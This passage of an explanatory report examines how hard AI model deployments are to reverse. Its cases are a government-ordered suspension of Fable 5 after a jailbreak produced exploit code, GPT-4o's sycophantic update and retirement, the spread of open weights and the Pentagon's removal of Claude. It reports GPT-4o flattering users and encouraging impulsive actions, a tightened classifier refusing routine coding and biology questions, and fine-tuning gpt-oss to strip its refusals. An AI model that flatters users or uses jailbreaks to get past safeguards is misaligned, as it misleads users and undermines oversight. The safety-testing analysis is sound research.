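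Many customers reach models through an intermediary, and what happened to their software depended on how that company handled the cutoff. Vercel announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that customers had lost the model and that it did not know if or when the model would return. According to LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, anyone who requested Fable 5 by name got an error, while automatic routing skipped it. Cosmic, whose customers run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), switched every Fable 5 agent to Opus 4.8. Its article *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, which is also an advertisement for its service, reports no downtime.

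Returning an error stops the customer's work but lets the customer know that something has changed. An automatic switch keeps the work going with a model that the customer may never have tested on it, which is close to the problem Soto Valero warned developers about. Cosmic's switch also left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 after the suspension ended, until someone changed them back.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours when an older one is ready to replace it. But Fable 5 was only three days old, which gave customers little time to build anything on it. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about two earlier withdrawals. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta removed Galactica, which made things up, after three days. Users had not come to depend much on either. The swaps in Marshall's survey, by contrast,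 involved working systems and usually took weeks. If the government had ordered the same shutdown a year after launch, Anthropic might have carried it out just as fast, but its customers would probably have needed much longer to recover.

### Bringing the model back

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 full days. Over the first two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards.

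Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June the government approved its return for a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). An approved list was practical for Mythos 5 because Anthropic had always chosen its users individually. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, though customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

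Fable 5 came back with tighter restrictions. Anthropic had always set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. The new classifier blocked more of them. When it flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic acknowledged that this would happen more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were also complaining that the model refused basic questions about biology. A customer who used Fable 5 for ordinary programming lost it for 18 days and then got back a somewhat less useful version.

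Subscribers also lost some of what they had paid for. When Fable 5 returned, their plans would include it for only a week, and for no more than half of their weekly usage. After that week, they would have to buy credits to use it. That was fewer included days than Anthropic had first promised, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. Anthropic later extended the period to 12 July.

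The government also attached conditions, under which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needs its own AI. Customers outside the United States now have a reason to keep a fallback even if Fable 5 never causes trouble.

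### Was the shutdown justified?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026). Officials also maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had acted reluctantly after he refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

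Anthropic's main reply was that withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody, because other models could do the same things. It tested several, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says all of them could produce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and called the government's response "way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

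Almost all of this technical evidence comes from Anthropic, and Moussouris read the report because Anthropic gave it to her. Anthropic also changed its description of the jailbreak slightly. On 12 June it described a technique for finding a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and on 30 June it added that the model had written exploit code for one of them. But the comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to check, and the government let Fable 5 return with a fix for one narrow technique. Both facts suggest that this jailbreak was not very dangerous.

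On the Friday, though, officials could not be sure the problem would stay narrow. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. Despite thousands of hours of testing, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks many kinds of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic wrote that someone probably would eventually. An official who suspected that Amazon had found the first step towards one had some reason to want the model offline while experts investigated.

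The two sides also disagreed about who had been reckless. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Both statements could be true, because Anthropic said at launch that it could not rule out jailbreaks.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for a correction before release so that people do not have to argue about them in an emergency. No such threshold existed for jailbreaks. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for scoring them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score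 very low on the first criterion. The scale would speed up the decision only if governments accepted it too.

### Two reversals of GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, long the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT, involved no government order. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in a 2 May post that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

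Before launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The company launched the update and watched the reaction over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.

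OpenAI made a partial correction that night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That was roughly five times as long as Anthropic took to cut off Fable 5, although OpenAI also had an older version ready. OpenAI said it took the time to keep the service stable. It was replacing the model while some 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic only had to stop answering requests for Fable 5 and leave customers to choose a replacement.

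The second reversal involved the whole model and took about six months. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where people had used it for over a year. Many users objected strongly, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models they relied on had been a mistake.

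The usual preparations would not have prevented this. OpenAI had a substitute that it considered better, and people who only used the app could switch without any engineering work. But the new model did not replace GPT-4o for users who valued its warmth and conversational style, or for others who said they needed more time to move their creative work. OpenAI says it used their complaints to shape the personality of later models and to give users more control over the tone of the answers.

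On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because free users had not been able to choose it since August. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is probably hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI could accept the six-month delay because it was replacing an old product. If it had discovered a danger that required removing GPT-4o urgently, the same attachment would have put pressure on it to keep the model running.

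### What a shutdown leaves behind

Shutting down a hosted model stops it from producing anything new but does nothing about what it has already produced. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who obtains the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and passes it on. The developer can close the account and restrict everyone else's access, which may prevent a second case, but it cannot take back the design. In milder cases, what remains can be faulty code that a company has installed or false information that readers have repeated. Replacing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a better one a few days later did not undo any impulsive decisions that users had already made with its encouragement.

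Agents leave more to undo after a withdrawal because they act directly. They may have sent emails, changed records or spent money before anyone notices a fault, and someone then has to find and undo each action separately. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic corrections where a failure could spread faster than people can respond. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. A shutdown as fast as Fable 5's would have come hours too late to prevent that loss. However, a system that shuts down on false alarms creates problems of its own.

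Some of a model's abilities can also remain in other companies' models after it is withdrawn. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic has restricted how customers of its more recent models can edit earlier parts of a conversation, partly because people use such edits for what it calls "industrial-scale illicit distillation". Anthropic cannot withdraw a rival's model, so the only real protection is to block the copying in advance. Limiting the number of requests would help by reducing how many answers a rival can collect before a shutdown.

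Good records make some of the effects that remain after a model is withdrawn easier to deal with. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study and stop jailbreaks. It acknowledged that customers' dislike of the rule was a drawback. Similar records could help a developer find out who received a harmful answer or which agents acted on a faulty instruction. They are most useful when someone notices the problem quickly, as Amazon's researchers did. If a fault goes unnoticed for three months, the developer may already have deleted the records from when it began.

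## Releasing model weights to the public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that let Anthropic suspend Fable 5. It can no longer improve the safeguards, choose who has access or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes these options as "lost permanently" in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

### How copies spread

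Publication begins with an upload, usually to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. If the developer deletes the files before anyone downloads them, the reversal is complete. For a well-known model, there is very little time to do this. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how people use open models, shows that downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face grew as follows after its release in August 2025:

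| Time since release | Total downloads |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 429,000 |
| 14 days | 788,000 |
| 30 days | 2.7 million |
| 60 days | 6.5 million |
| 90 days | 10.3 million |
| 180 days | 21.5 million |

The total had reached 37.8 million by 23 May 2026. In the first week, people downloaded the model about 43 times a minute on average. At that rate, they would have downloaded it almost 12,000 times in the 4 hours and 38 minutes that Anthropic took to cut off Fable 5. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 4 September 2026, started at a similar pace, with 410,100 downloads after about a week, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

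Downloads are a poor measure of how many copies exist. Lambert and Brand count every request to Hugging Face for a model's files, including repeated requests from automated systems. But a company can download a model once and run it on thousands of machines, and many people download models from other websites. By March 2026, the Chinese models in Lambert and Brand's study had 1.15 billion downloads. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in 人民日报, China's main official newspaper, gives a government figure of more than 10 billion for Chinese open models worldwide. The two counts have different dates and cover different models, but the gap is so large that probably nobody knows the true number.

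On Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads each, and 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of a Hugging Face report. A developer that quickly deletes an obscure model may leave only a few copies behind, but a frontier model will almost certainly be among the most downloaded 1.5%.

After downloading the files, people upload them again under other accounts and on other sites, and cloud companies keep their own copies for customers. People also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular task, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. Each altered version is a new set of files, which other people can alter again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads from Hugging Face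 were of models at least two rounds of alteration away from the original.

More than 170,000 models have been built on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary. One of them is Sea-Lion v4, released in Singapore for South-East Asian languages. Sea-Lion would keep working even if Alibaba deleted every official copy of Qwen.

A developer could never fully recall a released model, however quickly it decided to try, because it would have to find every copy and persuade or force each owner to delete the files. Many copies end up on private computers, where they leave no public trace.

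### What a developer can still do

Deleting a model from its official download page stops new downloads and interrupts any software that fetches the model from that page each time it starts. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft removed its open model WizardLM-2 about a day after releasing it, saying it had forgotten to run a required toxicity test. Other people had already downloaded the files and soon put them back online, so the deletion mainly affected people who had not kept a copy.

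The developer can also ask websites and cloud companies to remove their copies. Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute models as the natural place to control access once the weights are public. Removal could be quite effective for the largest models, because they need expensive hardware and many people therefore use them through hosting companies, which can stop offering them. Casual use of a dangerous model might then fall sharply, although anyone with the files and enough hardware could continue using it.

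If a developer changes a model's licence, the new terms cover only copies obtained under them. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants most of its rights irrevocably to anyone who follows its terms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that developers are moving away from such permissive licences towards ones with rules on acceptable use. A developer has grounds to sue a company that breaks these rules, but has to find the company first. Tse and colleagues describe two techniques that may help. Investigators can sometimes infer which original model an altered version came from, and a developer can hide a watermark in the weights that remains detectable after alteration. Both would be more useful against a business with a public product than against a criminal working in private.

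A better model can draw users away from an old one, sometimes quickly. In January 2025, Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the text that the leading open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. By August they had dropped out of its monthly top ten, according to Lambert and Brand. People who build on a model switch more slowly, and Llama remained the basis for roughly a tenth of the new modified models on Hugging Face until at least March 2026. But someone who keeps an old model because it helps them do harm has no reason to switch to a safer one.

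### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Few measures work after a release, so developers have a strong reason to build protection into the weights beforehand. But anyone who holds the weights can usually remove a model's safeguards by training it further. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions still contains the knowledge needed to answer them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from all the text. For the others, a filter removed documents containing several terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. A milder one used a small AI classifier to recheck suspicious documents in the last stage of training,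 and removed about 5% of the documents at that stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models scored much lower on biology relevant to weapons, and no better than chance on one form of the test. They did about as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about those topics, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps, but filtering was still effective at the end. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it was enough to undo the main alternative, "circuit breaking", which disrupts the way a finished model processes dangerous material.

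Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, and the two methods together gave the best protection overall, but nothing O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with supplied information. Their models were small by current standards, and each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, far less computing than a well-funded attacker could use.

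OpenAI's experience suggests that mild filtering achieves little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter tried to remove the topic almost completely.

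In July 2026, AISI reported that safeguards hardly hindered its cybersecurity tests of two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, the US government centre that also tested Fable 5's safeguards, found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyberattacks. Filtering may be harder in cybersecurity because much of what an attacker needs to know is also ordinary programming knowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

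Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Under OpenAI's threshold, a model has High capability in biology roughly when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

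Developers of open models had usually measured how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because attackers can change the model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing power, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser, and another on cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to break into deliberately vulnerable software.

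OpenAI researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below the High threshold. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about as good as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The cybersecurity training barely helped, and the altered model stayed behind o3. Neither could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints.

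OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High capability even after this training. The company released the model after also finding that, on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

This was a sensible way to assess an irreversible decision, because it measured what other people could turn the model into. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because Wallace and colleagues gave those models no malicious training and so probably overstated the lead of gpt-oss. But they acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that an attacker might get more out of the model by restoring the text OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also tested the model with the best methods it had in 2025, but attackers will be able to use methods invented later on copies of the model.

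### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question reflects an argument from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked critics of open models to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. Without that comparison, an evaluator may blame a model for providing information available in any good library. They examined the research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that it was not good enough to establish the marginal risk. Anthropic made a similar argument when it objected that other models could write the same exploit as Fable 5.

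Marginal risk is the right way to judge the effect of one release, but it can mislead when many developers use it one after another. Suppose each developer considers a release acceptable if its model is at most 3% more capable than the best existing open model. After 24 releases at that limit, the best open model is about twice as capable, although no single release looked important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They also say they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because so little can be done after publication. That reasoning seems incomplete, since being unable to correct a mistake is also a reason to set a firm limit on absolute risk.

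Releasing weights also has benefits. AISI notes that people can run open models without sending their data to anyone, adapt them to particular tasks and use them for safety research that requires the weights. Defenders can also use them. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for help when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster, giving the example that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

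### Protection against withdrawal

Many users choose open models partly because nobody can recall them. People who wanted to keep GPT-4o in 2026 had no way to do so, but they could have kept it indefinitely if OpenAI had published the weights. A government can ban the use of an open model, but neither it nor the developer can switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

The suspension of Fable 5 made this argument much more prominent. 李 (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, reports that shares linked to Chinese open-model developers rose sharply the following Monday. The head of Applied Compute, which builds custom models for businesses and so stands to gain, said the company had heard more about wanting to avoid a single supplier in the past month than in the whole previous year. The Chinese developer MiniMax presented its latest release partly as a response to Washington.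 In India, the suspension prompted proposals for a $5 billion annual fund for domestic AI and calls to adopt open models, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

In July, Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed an open letter on open weights, although it had made the same argument as the letter when Fable 5 was banned, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September, US policymakers had considered and rejected a ban on open weights.

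It is less clear that the suspension changed what people use. 人民日报 reports that by mid-November Chinese models had been the most used on OpenRouter for 29 weeks in a row, so their lead began in late April, more than six weeks before the suspension. Price is a likely reason for it. One long cybersecurity test cost AISI about $85 with either of two Claude models. At advertised prices, it would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

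The protection is also incomplete for customers who use an open model through a hosting company, because that company can cut them off. They can look for another host with exactly the same model, though, which should save most of the rewriting and retesting that changing models requires. Customers who run the model themselves avoid even that disruption, but they have to pay for the machines and handle security. If someone discovers a serious flaw, each of them also has to learn about it and install a corrected version, whereas the developer of a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once.

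### How far open models trail the frontier

The marginal risk of publishing a model depends partly on how soon somebody else will publish an equally capable one. According to 凤凰网's summary of the most recent estimate, in Hugging Face's autumn report (30 November 2026), the leading open models reach the level of the best closed ones after two to five months. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026.

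The lag is longer in some areas. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months for cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A later estimate for cybersecurity, from October, is six to seven months (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers prepare their models for the public ones. A frontier developer that keeps its weights private can therefore expect open models to match its current model within a year, and quite possibly within six months.

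A short lag before another developer publishes an equal model reduces the harm that a release causes and the benefit of withholding it by the same amount, since much of that harm would have happened soon anyway. Suppose that misuse of a published model does 10 units of harm a month for the four months that defenders need to adapt, and 2 units a month after that. Suppose also that defenders can start preparing now, whether or not the developer publishes. If the other model will arrive in 12 months, withholding this one avoids 4 × 10 + 8 × 2 = 56 units of harm. If it will arrive in four months, withholding avoids 40 units, and if it will arrive in one month, only 10.

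In the second case, a four-month delay brings more than two-thirds of the benefit of the longest delay, which is three times as long. A short delay can be well worth having if defenders use it, which is why AISI calls the lag "preparation time". Defenders need that time. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The delay is worth much less if defenders do not know what to prepare for or cannot use the closed model to find their weaknesses.

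The developer of the best open model needs to know how far its model is ahead of the next open one, rather than how far it lags behind the closed frontier. That lead can be tiny. In one software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each solved 69% of the tasks, according to 凤凰网. If either developer had withheld its model, anyone who wanted that level of ability could have used the other one.

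This reasoning can lead every developer to publish a model that all of them would prefer to keep private. Each is right that holding back alone would achieve little, but if they all held back, the delay could be much longer. The lag partly depends on their choices, so it cannot show what an agreement or a law covering all of them would achieve. Such an agreement would have to include China, because the leading open models are mostly Chinese.

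### Leaks and theft

A developer can lose control of its weights without deciding to publish them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the model was already circulating.

Limited release offers weak protection when recipients get the model files. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000. The developer can lower the risk by keeping the group small or by letting researchers work with the model on the developer's computers.

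Theft can be worse than a leak in one respect, because a thief who wants an advantage will probably keep the weights secret. The developer may then not know about the theft, in which case it cannot warn anyone and may believe it can still withdraw the model. If someone had stolen Fable 5's weights before June 2026, the suspension would have cut off every legitimate customer but left the thief's copy running.

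A stolen hosted model may also be less protected than one its developer meant to publish. Many of Fable 5's safeguards were separate classifiers that a thief would not need to copy or run. The developer of an open model knows it must rely on safeguards built into the weights, and it can test the model under hostile training before release, as OpenAI did. The developer of a hosted model could run the same test to learn how much harm a theft might do, and so how much to spend on preventing one.

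## Building a model into critical work

A model built into critical work can be hard to remove even when it is easy to switch off and a rival's model is available. The US Defense Department took more than seven months to remove Anthropic's models from its systems because it had to replace what its staff and suppliers had built around them. By contrast, Anthropic only had to stop a service when it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, which took less than five hours.

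### Layers of dependence

Integration usually begins with prompts, the written instructions given to a model. Staff reword a prompt until the answers are good enough, so the final wording suits the model they tested it on. When the Pentagon compared possible replacements for Claude, testers found that the models answered the same prompts differently and that adapting the prompts to each model gave better results, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Switching models therefore means rewriting the prompts and checking the new answers against cases where the right answer is known. An organisation that has kept such cases can do this fairly quickly, but others have to create them first.

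Engineers then connect the model to databases and other programs, some of which come to rely on the exact format of its answers. Engineers have to find all these links before they can undo them. Software companies build on one another's products, so a customer may not realise that an application depends on a particular model, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, thought contractors might struggle even to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic (quoted in Alper, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026).

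Small differences between models matter more in agents and automated workflows, which combine many prompts and links and often run without anyone reading each answer. If a workflow has ten steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole workflow succeeds about 90% of the time. With a replacement that gets each step right 97% of the time, it succeeds only about 74% of the time, assuming that errors at different steps are independent. Engineers therefore have to retest the whole workflow as well as its parts.

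In fields such as defence and medicine, an organisation may also need official approval before it can use a new model. Engineers cannot shorten this step much, because someone else does the review. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months.

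Kahn says that over months of use, staff learn which requests a model handles badly and which answers need a second look. After a switch to another model, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. She worries that this slightly raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. To adjust, staff need time with the new model, preferably on work where mistakes do little damage.

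A model also becomes harder to remove when people lose the skill to do the work themselves. While they still have that skill, an organisation can switch the model off before finding a replacement. Once they have lost it, the organisation has to retrain them, hire others, or keep the model running until a replacement is ready.

Some of this work can overlap. For example, engineers can rewrite prompts while officials review the new model, but most staff cannot practise with it until it has been approved. The total time therefore depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, which in a heavily regulated organisation will probably include the approval.

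### The Pentagon's dependence on Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's approval process for classified networks. Its model Claude reached those networks through a partnership with Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon's cloud service. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was still the only model available there in February 2026, although ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems.

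Claude's most important role was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to speed up intelligence analysis and the choice of targets. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised large numbers of intelligence reports, including during the war with Iran (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Kahn describes Claude as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and says it had no connection to weapons controls.

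Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for all lawful purposes. On 27 February President Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries.

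The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, implemented the order in a memo on 6 March. She gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, starting with the most critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. She alone could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with no viable alternative. Contractors also had to remove the products from their defence work and certify that they had done so.

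### What people expected in March

People close to the work gave very different estimates of how hard it would be to replace Anthropic's model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But sources told Reuters that many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. In *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), Reuters said it could not establish how long that would take. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

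Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest estimate, telling Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. The estimates differ partly because installing a model, rebuilding the software around it and getting a new system certified are different jobs.

According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, some Pentagon staff delayed as the orders arrived because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One official said that people were again doing some searches of large datasets by hand, in tools such as Excel, after Claude had been doing them. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose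 between moving fully to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

The offices' delay was partly a sensible response to uncertainty. If there was a good chance the order would be withdrawn, waiting could save an office from paying for two migrations. But the same reasoning slows any reversal that staff doubt will last.

### How the removal went

The Pentagon started testing rival models in early March, with 25 heavy users of AI from five regional commands. A senior official told Bloomberg that the users resisted the alternatives less than the department had expected. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks. It adds that some contracts were unfinished and the announcements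 gave no dates.

Breaking Defense obtained a second memo from Davies, almost identical to the first, that moved the deadline by restarting the 180 days on 2 April.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban; the Pentagon has six months, until about 27 August |
| 6 March | 7 | Davies sets a 180-day deadline, which falls on 2 September |
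| 2 April | 34 | Davies's second memo moves the deadline to 29 September |
| 1 May | 63 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight other companies |
| 21 May | 83 | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 9 July | 132 | The Air Force's research laboratory formally tells contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September |
| 10 September | 195 | A senior official says the transition is about 90% complete |
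| 5 October | 220 | The Pentagon says its use of Claude has ended |

Passing the instruction down took much of this time. The Air Force's order was less than a page long, but it came seven weeks after Davies's second memo, and the laboratory's formal notice to contractors followed seven weeks after that. Contractors then had to notify their own suppliers. In April, General Atomics, a large defence company, told its suppliers to review the rule and be ready to confirm that they complied (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026).

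Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave reporters the 90% figure on 10 September. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). The Pentagon announced on 5 October that use had ended, 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline and six days after the final one.

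Accounts differ on when Maven moved off Claude. The BBC's sources said that Claude was still in the system about a week before 5 October, but Michael said that Maven had moved months earlier. Both could be partly right if different users left at different times. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, report that a Marine Corps colonel said as early as 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. Michael may also have meant that Palantir had finished its part of the work. But he said "all", and he had a reason to present the transition as a success.

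The difference matters to anyone using Maven to estimate how long it takes to replace a model. In late May, Bloomberg reported that the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven. If that was accurate and Michael was also right, Maven moved off Claude about three to four and a half months after the order. If the BBC's sources were right, at least part of the move took seven months.

### What the Pentagon lost

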